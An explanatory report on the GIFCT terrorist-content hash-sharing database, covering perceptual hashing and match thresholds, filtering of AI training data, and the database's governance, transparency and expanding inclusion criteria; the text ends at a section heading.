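# Terrorist-content hash-sharing databases and what they teach about filtering AI training data

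## How hash matching and training-data filtering work

A hash-sharing database is a list of digital fingerprints that several organisations share, so that each can recognise files another has identified as harmful. Such lists were first widely used against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Since 2017, technology companies have also shared one for terrorist and violent extremist content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-funded non-profit, now runs it.

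Companies that train AI models have a related problem, because the large collections of web text and images they use also contain extremist material. Developers filter these collections in several ways, some of which closely resemble the methods platforms use on uploads. Whether a shared list like GIFCT's would work for this filtering depends first on what each technique can do.

### From upload to decision

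A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The program turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares. Each square brighter than the average becomes a 1, and each darker one becomes a 0. Reading the squares in order gives 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 for Ofcom's sample picture. The same picture always produces the same string, which takes up far less space than the picture.

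When a user posts an image, the platform's software computes its hash and searches the list for that hash or a similar one. Each entry in the shared database has labels for the type of content, the terrorist group behind it and the behaviour involved, and members can record whether they agree with the entry. GIFCT lets its members decide how to respond to a match. Their policies differ, so the same match may lead to a deletion on one service and to nothing on another. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, written by Thorley (2023) as GIFCT's director of technology, describes a match as a way of bringing content up for review against the platform's own rules.

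Members share hashes and labels, but not users' data. Ofcom cites work in which researchers produced recognisable approximations of pictures from their perceptual hashes, and Thorley acknowledges signs of the same weakness. GIFCT's statement that nobody can reverse-engineer a hash into the original is therefore a little too strong.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only exact copies. By design, changing even one pixel in a picture produces a completely different hash. False matches almost never happen, but anyone who saves the picture in another format evades the list, often without meaning to. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test by Australian police and university researchers, note that the services people use to share files make such changes automatically.

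A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone slightly alters the image or video. Examples include PhotoDNA, from Microsoft and Dartmouth College, and PDQ, which Facebook released as open source in 2019 and GIFCT's database supports. A PDQ hash has 256 bits. Roughly, the program reduces the picture to a 16-by-16 table of numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their hashes differ. The hashes of unrelated pictures match by chance at about half the positions, so they differ at about 128.

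The hash captures the layout of the whole image without identifying what the image shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may. By the same logic, a hash of one camera's footage of an attack will not match footage from a second camera.

### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to choose the match threshold, which is how close two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) took a million photographs from Flickr, altered 250,000 of them in ordinary ways and measured how far each altered copy's hash was from the original's. They give the distances as fractions. The table shows their PDQ averages in bits, with three possible thresholds applied.

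| Compared with the original | Average distance (of 256 bits) | Match at 10? | Match at 30? | Match at 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Thumbnail | 18 | no | yes | yes |
| Copy with a small watermark | 26 | no | yes | yes |
| Copy with 5% cropped from each side | 83 | no | no | yes |
| Mirror image | 127 | no | no | no |
| Unrelated picture | 128 | no | no | no |

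PDQ's developers recommend a threshold of 30 bits for confident matches. A platform that raised it to 90 would start to catch the typical cropped copy, but it would also make more wrong matches. Distances between unrelated pictures cluster around 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. If they follow a bell curve, about two in a million unrelated pairs fall within 90 bits of each other. The platform compares every upload with every entry in the shared database, which by Thorley's count held hashes of about 280,000 distinct images in 2023. By this rough calculation, about four in ten innocent uploads would match something at a threshold of 90, and practically none would at 30.

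The distances between real pictures' hashes don't fit a bell curve neatly. The closest of McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million random pairs differed by only about 10 bits, well inside the recommended threshold, though a pair that close may be two shots of the same scene.

Average match rates also hide large differences between types of alteration. Dalins and colleagues ran PDQ on 225,887 images from police investigations. At a threshold of 30, it matched 99.96% of the copies they had converted to another format but missed just over half of those they had stamped with a large opaque logo. They could match some cropped and rotated copies by computing extra hashes for each image and raising the threshold to nearly 60, but they warned that both steps would produce more false matches. A recent benchmark, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), set the threshold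 to meet a false-match rate fixed in advance, and PDQ then recognised about half of the altered images.

### Errors in the list and errors in the matching

Hash matching can flag an innocent post because of two largely unrelated kinds of error. A labelling error is an item on the list that does not meet the inclusion criteria, the rules on what members may add. If a moderator adds a wedding video by mistake, for example, every copy of that video will match, even though the matching works correctly. A matching error occurs when the system mistakes an innocent file for an item on the list. This can happen even when the list is sound, for example if the hash of a holiday photograph happens to differ from a listed hash by only 28 bits.

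Matching errors and labelling errors also need different remedies. A stricter threshold, or a switch to cryptographic hashes, reduces matching errors but not labelling errors. To find labelling errors, someone has to look at the original file, which is often hard. Ofcom points out that when the operator has not kept the originals, or the law forbids keeping them, outsiders may be unable to establish why an entry is on the list. In its later *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom treats the two sources of error separately. It advises more human review where a platform has tuned its matching to catch as many copies as possible, and also where the hashes on the list are unverified.

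Neither term applies when a newspaper reprints a still from a propaganda video. The entry and the match are both correct, and only someone who reads the article can see that the use is legitimate. The platform makes this kind of error when it decides what to do after the match.

Two common measures of error are precision and the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged files that were flagged correctly. If a system flags 1,000 files and 990 of them are correct matches, its precision is 99%. The false positive rate is the share of all innocent files that the system wrongly flags, including the many that nobody ever looks at. When harmful files are rare, a system can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision.

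Hash matching with high precision can still miss many matches. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes removing duplicates from a large collection of medical images. Of the pairs its perceptual hash flagged, 99% were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs that fell outside the threshold.

### How developers assemble a training corpus

A language model learns most of what it knows from a vast body of text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Image models learn from pictures with captions. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves and what it refuses by training it further, for instance on sample instructions with good answers and on human preferences between answers. A company that does not want its model to write propaganda can use post-training to teach it to decline. It can also use a pretraining filter, which is any method that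 removes documents or passages before pretraining starts.

Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. That is too much for people to read, so developers run it through a series of automatic filters that need little computation. One keeps only the languages they want; this step alone removed 61.7% of the web pages considered for Dolma, an open corpus. Others remove pages that are too short or too repetitive, favour text that resembles books or Wikipedia, and delete duplicates. Developers then mix what is left with code, books and other sources in chosen proportions. Removing harmful material is another step in this sequence, and it must also need little enough computation to run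 on all the text.

### Four kinds of filter

The crudest filter is a web-address blocklist, which checks only a page's address. It drops everything from listed sites, or every page whose address contains a listed word. The RefinedWeb team used both methods. Blocklists take almost no computation, but they discard harmless pages on listed sites and miss propaganda reposted on ordinary ones.

Word-list filters check the text of each page. C4, an English corpus, excludes every page that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words. According to Albalak and colleagues, the RefinedWeb team objected that such lists often remove legal and medical writing. The problem is probably worse for extremist content, since a manifesto and a news report about it share much of their vocabulary.

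Developers adopted hashes in training-data filtering mainly to find duplicates. One text pipeline, CCNet, standardises each document, computes a cryptographic hash and compares the first 64 bits. To find near-copies, developers often use MinHash, which cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, applies many hash functions to them and keeps the smallest value from each function. Comparing these values gives an estimate of how much two documents overlap. Developers could use the same methods to check documents against an outside list of known extremist texts. They would then have to remove every copy of a listed text, whereas deduplication normally keeps one.

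Image datasets have the same threshold problem. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion image-caption pairs to 103.8 million and used perceptual hashes to remove near-exact copies. The hashes of flipped and cropped copies could differ as much as those of unrelated images, so no threshold reliably separated the two, and the team added a trained copy detector. Such detectors also have thresholds. The detector in *FineVision* (2025), which describes another image training set, grouped charts that shared a template but showed different numbers, and still missed matching hand drawings.

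The fourth kind of filter is the classifier, a model that scores how well content fits a category, including content it has never seen. Developers train it on labelled examples, pick a cut-off score and discard anything that scores beyond it. Text classifiers are often very simple because they must score billions of pages. Aubin and colleagues combined several classifiers for sexual and otherwise unsuitable images and removed an image if any of them flagged it. They accepted some wrong removals to miss fewer unsuitable images, and this step removed 1.19 million images.

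### Known items and new ones

Hash matching recognises only known items, so it misses a new manifesto until somebody finds it, assesses it and adds its hash to the list. A classifier can assess new material and may catch the manifesto at once, but it may also flag a historian's essay on the same movement.

In November 2026, British regulator Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommended hash matching for terrorism content and, separately, technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. The measures are not yet in force. The minister's statement on them, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), started a 40-day period in which Parliament may object.

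Unlike a classifier's score, a hash match can be traced to a specific entry on the list, so someone who disputes the match can ask which entry produced it and whether that entry belongs there. But the shared database is of limited use for filtering the text a model learns from. In 2023 it held about 370,000 distinct items, of which, by Thorley's figures, some 200 related to PDFs and the rest were images and videos.

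Developers have good reasons to filter extremist material out of training data. Some of the material in web collections is illegal. Models also memorise text more readily the more often it appears in the corpus, and this effect is stronger in larger models, so a manifesto that supporters have reposted thousands of times is a likely candidate for recitation. But some people want models to help moderators, or to argue with someone drifting towards a violent movement. A model needs to recognise slogans and coded phrases to do either, and Albalak and colleagues report an experiment in which toxicity filters made models less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity. How much does filtering weaken a model's ability to recognise extremist material, and can post-training restore it?

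## How the shared terrorist-content database has been governed

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced GIFCT in June 2017, intending it partly as a service to other companies. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) quotes a statement from GIFCT's first anniversary, in which the founders spoke of helping smaller companies with "fewer resources and less experience tackling terrorist content".

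The founders had the staff to find and assess terrorist content. In 2021 a few large companies still supplied most of the hashes, so smaller members depended on those companies' judgments. GIFCT has since changed who manages the database and who may use it, but technology companies still hold every vote on its board.

### From consortium to non-profit

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT's members responded by developing a joint procedure for such attacks, and in 2020 GIFCT became an independent non-profit with its own executive director and staff. The database stayed on ThreatExchange, a Facebook system for sharing threat information.

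Late that year GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy. The resulting report, *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), drew on consultations with the member companies and about 40 other people and organisations. GIFCT paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. The report is the fullest outside account of how the database worked in those years. It covers GIFCT itself but not the conduct of individual members, which is a large gap because the members decide what happens after a match.

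Allison-Hope and colleagues saw why GIFCT should run its own database but doubted that it had the money or the engineers. They pointed out that similar databases, including one for child abuse material, had struggled for resources. GIFCT nonetheless took over management from Meta, formerly Facebook, in 2022.

After the handover, GIFCT had to decide who could use the database, because the founders had set it up before GIFCT had membership criteria and some companies had been using it without joining. According to GIFCT's fourth annual transparency report (2022), 14 companies had access in July 2021, and five of them were not members. GIFCT told these five that they could keep access only if they signed a new information-sharing agreement and started applying for membership. All five eventually lost access. Nine existing members and three newer ones signed the agreement, so 12 of the 22 members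 could use the database by late 2022.

The new rule made access depend on the obligations of membership, which are to publish transparency reports, let users appeal and publicly commit to human rights. The five non-member services had never shown GIFCT that they did any of this. But the rule also took a safety tool away from them, which is in some tension with the founders' promise to help companies outside their own group.

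### Who can change the list

To add a hash, a member finds a file on its own service, decides that it meets the inclusion criteria, computes the hash and labels it. GIFCT describes no second approval before other members can use the entry. Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted GIFCT to require human review before every addition, ideally by two people, with a senior colleague giving final approval. They accepted that small companies might manage with fewer reviewers.

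GIFCT can also add entries. In 2022 it added hashes of attackers' manifestos that it had compiled with academics, and its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes a general power to create hashes.

Governments cannot add hashes to the database or see it. Some of the people BSR consulted feared that governments would influence it indirectly by pressing companies that were anxious about regulation. Allison-Hope and colleagues proposed letting governments suggest content, but only if a company or GIFCT checked each suggestion against the inclusion criteria. GIFCT would label any entry that began as a government suggestion and publish how many suggestions each government had made.

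Removing a hash is harder than adding one. In 2021 only the company that had added a hash could remove it, and GIFCT's later reports describe removals in the same way. A member that disagrees with a hash can ignore it on its own service and leave feedback visible to all members, but the company that added the hash decides whether to keep it. In 2022, for example, one company removed two hashes of a harmless music video after another member questioned them.

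This procedure relies on members checking each other's entries, but they seldom record doing so. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had feedback. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested a stronger safeguard, in which the database would automatically block any hash with a certain number of disputes until someone had reviewed it. GIFCT's reports for 2022, 2024 and 2025 describe the database but mention no such block.

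The company that added a hash may also be unable to check it, because platforms delete removed content once their retention period ends, partly to comply with privacy law. GIFCT's policy is generally to keep the hash so that members can still catch new copies. In 2022, members reviewed some of their entries and, as a precaution, removed the hashes whose originals they no longer had. This was sensible, but the rules left the decision to each company.

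### What happens after a match

Each GIFCT member chooses which hashes to use, often by label, and how to respond to a match, so adding a hash does not automatically trigger action on other platforms. GIFCT's diagram shows a platform that finds a match sending it to a human reviewer before acting. This is the intended process, and GIFCT does not publish figures on how often members follow it.

This independence is GIFCT's main answer to the fear that one company's mistake will spread across the internet, but its effectiveness depends on what members do in practice. Large companies told Allison-Hope and colleagues that they treated the database as a "source of tips and signals" to supplement their own much bigger efforts. For smaller companies, the database contributed very significantly to how much they removed.

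Critics had worried that small platforms would delete matches automatically because they could not afford reviewers. People who knew those companies said the opposite was often true, because many small platforms lacked the technology for automatic moderation and their staff had to look at the posts. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from interviews with people BSR did not name, and Allison-Hope and colleagues had no counts of what platforms did with their matches.

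The same independence makes it harder for a user to correct an error. GIFCT requires every member to offer appeals, and a user who wins one gets the post back on that platform. But the hash stays in the database, so the same video can match on another platform, where the user has to appeal again. The hash is removed only if the first platform shares its finding as feedback and the company that added the hash agrees. A user could therefore win several appeals without reaching the company that added the hash by mistake.

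### The Operating Board and the Independent Advisory Committee

The Operating Board provides GIFCT's budget, makes sure its operations match its mission, and helps confirm new members. During an attack, it formally decides whether members can start sharing hashes of footage the attackers produced.

For years GIFCT's board consisted only of founding companies. Allison-Hope and colleagues thought this could not last, and they asked GIFCT to consider giving companies half the board's votes and civil society groups and academics the other half. They would have kept governments off the board.

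The people BSR consulted disagreed about whether outsiders should have votes on GIFCT's board, and the split was not simply between companies and campaigners. Supporters argued that outsiders with votes would be more committed to the work and make GIFCT more accountable. Some opponents feared that companies would capture any civil society groups that joined the board, and thought these groups would be more useful as outside advisers with a clearer role. Others wanted GIFCT to remain an industry body. BSR recommended strengthening the advisers immediately and reviewing the board after two years.

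GIFCT changed its bylaws in 2024. Three founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, now have seats on the board, and the other members can elect up to two more companies each year. They chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT says this expansion reflects BSR's recommendations. BSR did suggest that companies other than the founders might join, but the larger part of its proposal was to give civil society a vote, and nobody from civil society has one.

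The Independent Advisory Committee has members from civil society, universities, governments and intergovernmental bodies. It advises the board, which can decline to follow the advice. People told BSR they worried about "consultation theater", meaning consultation for show. BSR therefore proposed that the committee make formal recommendations, that the board reply formally, and that GIFCT publish both.

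BSR also recommended that GIFCT publish the minutes of both bodies, with redactions where necessary. In its progress report, GIFCT (2022) rephrased this as publishing summaries of the minutes, and said that the board, the staff and the committee now formally shared minutes with one another. This may have helped the committee, but it did not make the minutes or summaries of them public.

The committee comments publicly through its chair's letter in GIFCT's annual report. In the 2024 report, the outgoing chair, Ghayda Hassan, criticised governments, civil society and the technology industry for falling short of "bold decisions". Hassan also hoped that GIFCT would recruit more widely than "subsidiary platforms", as several members belong to the same parent companies.

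The companies also gain influence by funding GIFCT. It received about $3.8 million in 2025 from members and outside contributors, and made membership dues compulsory that year. It spent about $216,000, or roughly 7% of its expenses, on the database and incident response combined. A programme of independent audits would be a substantial new cost for an organisation of this size.

### Getting in and getting out

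Applicants for GIFCT membership must meet six criteria. They need a public policy against terrorist or violent extremist activity, a way to handle reports and appeals, an interest in new technical tools, regular transparency reports, a commitment to human rights, and support for civil society groups that challenge extremism. GIFCT, its members and the Operating Board then confirm the new member.

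Until 2024 an outside organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, reviewed companies against these criteria and helped applicants meet them. GIFCT brought the work in-house in 2025 and planned to do the same with BSR's human rights reviews in 2026. GIFCT expects this to give companies more direct support, but it also means that GIFCT now judges whether the companies it wants to recruit qualify.

Outsiders learn little about how GIFCT decides which companies to admit, as TikTok's case shows. WIRED reported in 2024 that GIFCT had rejected TikTok's application. TikTok had taken part in GIFCT's working groups in 2022 and 2023, and GIFCT admitted it in 2025. The annual report announcing the admission did not mention the earlier rejection or explain what had changed.

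None of the six criteria concerns a company's owner or home country. Allison-Hope and colleagues had advised GIFCT to recruit more members from outside the United States and to consider how local laws, government pressure and ownership might affect a company's promises. They also warned against assuming that foreign companies were riskier. If GIFCT considers these factors, it could add them to the published criteria so that applicants know what they have to show.

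By the time GIFCT published its report for 2024, X (formerly Twitter) was no longer on the board, which consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, but it was still listed among the companies using the database or preparing to. In 2025 X left GIFCT altogether, "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", in GIFCT's words. GIFCT is a voluntary body and could do little to stop it. X also lost the use of other companies' hashes, since access now depends on membership.

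X's departure also exposed a gap in the removal rules. If only the company that added a hash can remove it, somebody has to be responsible for the hashes of a company that has left, but GIFCT's report for 2025 gives no rule for this. The total number of hashes rose that year, so X's departure evidently did not remove a large share of the database.

Seven platforms joined GIFCT in 2025, a record, bringing the total to 39. One was Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. GIFCT's report lists 23 members that have connected to the database or are doing so. Anthropic and TikTok are not among them, though the list may be incomplete because GIFCT introduces it with the word "include". GIFCT also describes the listed members as focusing mainly on content that users post, which is not Anthropic's main business. Members get research, briefings and help during attacks whether or not they use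 the hashes, so Anthropic's membership is not evidence that it checks its training data, or anything else, against the database.

### What GIFCT publishes

GIFCT publishes more about the database than it once did. Its annual reports give the number of hashes and of distinct items, the labels, the attacks that led to hash sharing and the inclusion criteria. Most of these figures describe what is in the database, and readers can learn very little from them about how it affects people's posts.

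In 2021, Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested a much longer set of disclosures, with GIFCT publishing some of the figures and its members publishing the rest. The table compares the main suggestions with GIFCT's report for 2025.

| Suggested disclosure | In GIFCT's report for 2025? |
|---|---|
| Hashes by type of content and by attack | Yes |
| Which companies added the hashes | No |
| Disputed hashes, with reasons | Only that about 2% had feedback, most of it agreeing with the entry |
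| Removed hashes, with reasons | Possible reasons, but no numbers |
| Content that governments suggested | No |
| Posts that members removed after a match | No |
| Users' appeals and their results | No |

Even the published figures can be hard to interpret. GIFCT reports that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, and also that the total grew by about 123,500. Both can be true only if members removed almost no hashes. Yet the number of distinct images fell slightly, from about 330,000 to 329,000, which suggests that members removed some entries. Most likely, 123,500 is the net change and GIFCT reported it as the number added. In that case, readers cannot work out how many hashes members removed.

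GIFCT now publishes less than before in some respects. In 2022 it gave the exact number of hashes with feedback and how much of that feedback agreed or disagreed. In its reports for 2024 and 2025 it wrote only that the "vast majority" of feedback agreed. GIFCT's report for 2022 and its *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) each have a section on requests from law enforcement, and in the report for 2022 GIFCT stated that no government had made a formal request for data or access. The report for 2024 has no such section.

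GIFCT could ask its members for some of the missing figures. It already requires each member to publish a regular transparency report, but it describes this as a report with "numbers of takedowns in general", so a company can comply without disclosing whether it uses the database.

People working with GIFCT have asked it to be more transparent. In June 2021 GIFCT (2021) published recommendations on its own transparency from a working group led by Microsoft and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In 2022 GIFCT put off BSR's proposal for a process to agree on figures that platforms could track, leaving it for its board and advisory committee to consider the following year. GIFCT (2023) later published another group's list of such figures, which included the number of false positives and the number of posts platforms removed because of hash sharing rather than their own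 tools or users' reports.

### GIFCT's reply and the problem of outside review

GIFCT routinely says that it holds no source content. Members share hashes but keep the files, so GIFCT's staff cannot see what an entry shows. To check the quality of the database in 2022, GIFCT had to ask members to review samples of their own entries.

The reply explains why GIFCT cannot simply hand the database to an auditor, who would receive only millions of strings of digits and some labels. But it does not explain why figures on matches, removals and appeals are missing, since a platform can count its decisions without showing anyone a video. The reply is also less convincing for the entries GIFCT creates itself, because someone must have had the file to compute its hash.

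Almost everyone whom Allison-Hope and colleagues consulted agreed that a third party should review the database. The disagreement was over how to do it, and three options came up:

- Companies that add hashes could keep the matching files and let reviewers see them. This would give reviewers the actual evidence, but in many countries it is illegal to host terrorist content, and under US law companies can keep most removed content for only 90 days.
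- GIFCT could hold all the files in a central archive. Reviewers would then have a single place to look, and so would hackers. Opponents called such an archive a "honeypot" and thought the legal and privacy risks too great.
- Reviewers could compare the hashes with an existing collection of known terrorist content, such as the one that Tech Against Terrorism maintains. BSR thought this the most practical option in the short term, because it fits the way the database already works.

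The third option would confirm many good entries but would be less useful for finding errors, because it would leave the doubtful entries unresolved. A reviewer can be fairly confident that a hash belongs on the list if it matches something in a trusted collection. But when a hash matches nothing, the reviewer cannot tell whether the file is propaganda that the collection lacks or something harmless, such as a wedding video.

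BSR concluded that a comprehensive review might have to wait until governments changed the law to let companies keep removed content for such purposes. It recommended that GIFCT campaign for an exemption, which would also help prosecutors who need the footage as evidence of war crimes. In 2022 GIFCT reported that its discussions on this were continuing.

### What the critics want

The best-known criticism is *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), in which the legal scholar evelyn douek used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms remove content together without adequate oversight. When platforms moderate separately, they make different mistakes, and a speaker banned from one can go to another. When they share a list, the largest companies' judgments can become everyone's, and the public has no way to hold the group responsible. douek accepted that some cooperation is useful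 and asked for rules to make it accountable.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American online civil liberties group, made a similar complaint the same year in *One Database to Rule Them All*, an article by Svea Windwehr and Jillian York. The group worried most that platforms would wrongly remove lawful speech, especially news reports and recordings of human rights abuses, which can look much like propaganda. It also objected that people outside the companies cannot check what is on the list.

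The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that campaigns against extremist groups, argues by contrast that platforms leave too much terrorist material online. It wants them to remove known items faster and more consistently. In its view, the main fault of a voluntary scheme is that companies can do too little and still take credit for belonging.

Better figures would help all these critics. If members published how many posts matched the database, how many they removed and how many they restored on appeal, the Counter Extremism Project could see which platforms ignored matches, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation could see which ones removed too much.

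Their aims conflict over each member's freedom to decide what to do with a match. This freedom protects lawful speech, because a second company may notice an error that the first one missed. It also lets a company look at a real propaganda video and leave it up. GIFCT could require removal after every match, but then every platform that used the database would have to remove anything labelled by mistake. Because few people can check the entries, the present freedom seems safer. The case for mandatory removal would be stronger if independent reviewers could inspect the list first.

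### The 2024 review

GIFCT has commissioned one review of the database itself. In its *Year Four Working Groups*, GIFCT planned about five meetings between April and October 2024 to examine the inclusion criteria, find gaps and suggest additions. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, led the working group. Representatives of GIFCT's members took part, along with experts from six government and civil society organisations.

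START's researchers led the writing of the resulting report, GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which covers the state of the database, how members use it, and how well it and the inclusion criteria work. The review was narrower than BSR's assessment, which had covered the whole of GIFCT. It still fell well short of the independent audit that BSR's interviewees had wanted, which would test whether individual hashes belonged in the database.

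GIFCT described the recommendations as concrete proposals to make the database more transparent and accurate. One concern was low participation by members. Citing the group's findings, GIFCT committed to identifying and removing the barriers that keep members from giving feedback on hashes and using other functions. It also planned to refine the inclusion criteria. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out START's recommendations "throughout 2025".

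There is little public sign that GIFCT acted on START's recommendations. The hash-sharing chapter of GIFCT's report for 2025 does not mention START or list any recommendation as complete. About 2% of hashes had feedback, as in the previous year, and the report still links to the December 2022 version of the inclusion criteria. GIFCT did introduce a members' website and a new confidentiality agreement that lets investigators exchange information other than hashes. It also announced a group for 2026 that will look at audio, sharing web addresses and ways to refine the database. Some of these steps may follow from START's advice, but GIFCT does not say so.

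GIFCT has handled other reviews more openly. After BSR's assessment, it published a table of the recommendations and its progress on each, which lets outsiders see that GIFCT had scaled back its promise about minutes. A second working group in 2024 reviewed GIFCT's procedure for responding to attacks, and in September 2025 GIFCT launched a revised procedure and credited that group's recommendations. It has not published a comparable account of which of START's recommendations for the database it accepted, rejected or put off.

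## How the database's scope grew

The inclusion criteria that START reviewed in 2024 were much wider than those the founding companies agreed on in 2017. By 2024 GIFCT had added attackers' videos, manifestos, branded propaganda and some web addresses, and a group no longer had to be on a United Nations list for its material to qualify.

Critics call this kind of growth mission creep. They could mean that GIFCT changed the rules openly, that members stretched the existing rules without saying so, or that governments pushed the companies further than they wanted to go.

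### The United Nations list

In 2017, a file's hash could be added to the database only if a member had removed the file as terrorist content and its producer was on a UN Security Council sanctions list. GIFCT (2021) explained in its review of the criteria, *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, that there was no agreed international definition of terrorism and that the founders had needed common ground. Nearly all the hashes related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other groups on the list.

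GIFCT's accounts differ on which UN list this was. In 2021 it named the Consolidated List, which covers everyone under UN sanctions. In its report for 2025, it named the narrower "1267" list, which covers al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The Consolidated List includes the Taliban, but the 1267 list has not since 2011, when the UN moved them to a separate list.

A list of names is clear, since anyone can check whether a group is on it. But governments decide who goes on the Security Council's list, so the companies had in effect let the Council define terrorism for them. A list of organisations also doesn't clearly cover an attacker who doesn't belong to one.

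### Attack footage after Christchurch

The Christchurch gunman had no link to a listed group, so his March 2019 livestream fell outside the database's criteria. The companies made an exception and created a separate "crisis bank" of hashes for it. GIFCT said they did so because the material was spreading quickly between platforms and the New Zealand authorities had deemed it illegal. A government's decision therefore played some part in the first widening of the database's scope, although GIFCT does not say that any government demanded it.

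The written rule came afterwards. In April 2019 GIFCT's members drew up the Content Incident Protocol, which allowed them to share hashes of an attacker's footage if four conditions held:

- There had been a real-world terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event.
- Someone had recorded or livestreamed it.
- The footage showed murder or attempted murder.
- The footage was spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it seemed bound to reach them.

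The protocol extends beyond terrorism because it covers "mass violence" with or without a political motive. GIFCT has since activated it for attacks at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa.

By the end of 2025, members had been able to share hashes of footage from 13 attacks, and about 13% of all hashes were labelled as coming from one of them. By GIFCT's count, a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes and the Louisville attack for three. Four attacks (Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle) make up about 95% of the hashes labelled for attacks. These figures overstate the amount of distinct material, because one video can have many hashes. The whole database has about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six each.

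GIFCT has used this power fairly sparingly. In 2025 it activated its procedures for responding to attacks 14 times but opened hash sharing only twice, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, Russia. The revised procedures of September 2025 address a wider range of harms but still allow hash sharing only for footage that the perpetrator or an accomplice produced. In the other cases, members exchange information and advice.

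### The 2021 taxonomy report

Manifestos were added next. GIFCT's 2021 report opened with three, by the men who carried out the attacks in Oslo in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019. Members could share hashes of the Christchurch video, but none of the manifestos qualified for the database. The UN had not listed their far-right writers, and the manifestos circulated mainly as PDFs, while the database took only images and videos.

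GIFCT argued for including manifestos because attackers learn from one another's. The Christchurch gunman cited the Oslo attack as an inspiration. The El Paso gunman cited the Christchurch manifesto, as did a teenager in Singapore whose planned attack the authorities stopped. This is a good reason to list manifestos, which are also much easier to identify than "extremist content" in general. It does not prove that removing them would have prevented any of the later attacks, since a determined reader can find copies elsewhere.

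GIFCT prepared this change over about a year. In February 2021 its staff interviewed every member about what was technically feasible. It also put out an open call for proposals, received more than a dozen and published five of the resulting papers. The contributors included the University of Queensland with the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in London, and members of GIFCT's own advisory committee. Two academics, Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, drew on these papers and recommended criteria that would be neutral between ideologies, work in any country and cover the content as well as who made it.

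GIFCT then announced it would start with three new categories, which became attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda publications and web addresses. The categories were narrower than they sound. For example, according to GIFCT's report for 2022, a web address qualified only if the page hosted an attacker's own footage of the violence.

Members have added very little under the new categories. The number of distinct PDF items was still about 200 at the end of 2025, and GIFCT's total for that year includes no figure for web addresses.

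### From groups to behaviour

GIFCT now says its criteria are based on behaviour and no longer tied to any single government's list. A hash can have a label for a group on the UN list, a label for an attack, or one of four behavioural labels. At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a behavioural label, and some of these also had an attack label.

The four behavioural labels already existed in 2021, but as subdivisions of the UN category, so members used them only for content from listed groups. GIFCT now presents them as separate grounds for adding content to the database. The producer still matters, because GIFCT's report for 2022 describes the criteria as covering content from a "terrorist or violent extremist entity". But when the entity is not on a list, a company has to decide whether it fits that description. GIFCT noted in 2021 that governments and companies agree even less on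 how to define violent extremism than on how to define terrorism.

The table gives a rough comparison of the mix of labels before and after the change. GIFCT gave the 2021 figures as shares of all content, so they are recalculated here as shares of the UN category.

| Behavioural label | July 2021 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 83% | 76% |
| Graphic violence | 15% | 16% |
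| Recruitment and instruction | 2% | 6% |
| Imminent credible threats | 0.1% | 2% |

Glorification is by far the largest label and the hardest to define. GIFCT's 2021 definition covered content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". An Islamic State video celebrating a massacre clearly fits. A speech that calls an attack regrettable but understandable might also fit, because a reviewer could take that as condoning it. Recruitment and instruction, which includes practical guidance for would-be attackers, is much smaller at about 6%, although its share has roughly tripled.

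The graphic violence label may also have become broader. In 2021 it covered serious violence against "defenseless people", such as prisoners and obvious non-combatants. In its report for 2025, GIFCT described it as covering graphic violence related to terrorist or violent extremist events. If members apply that wording literally, the label could now include footage of two armed groups fighting.

### What the ideology figures can show

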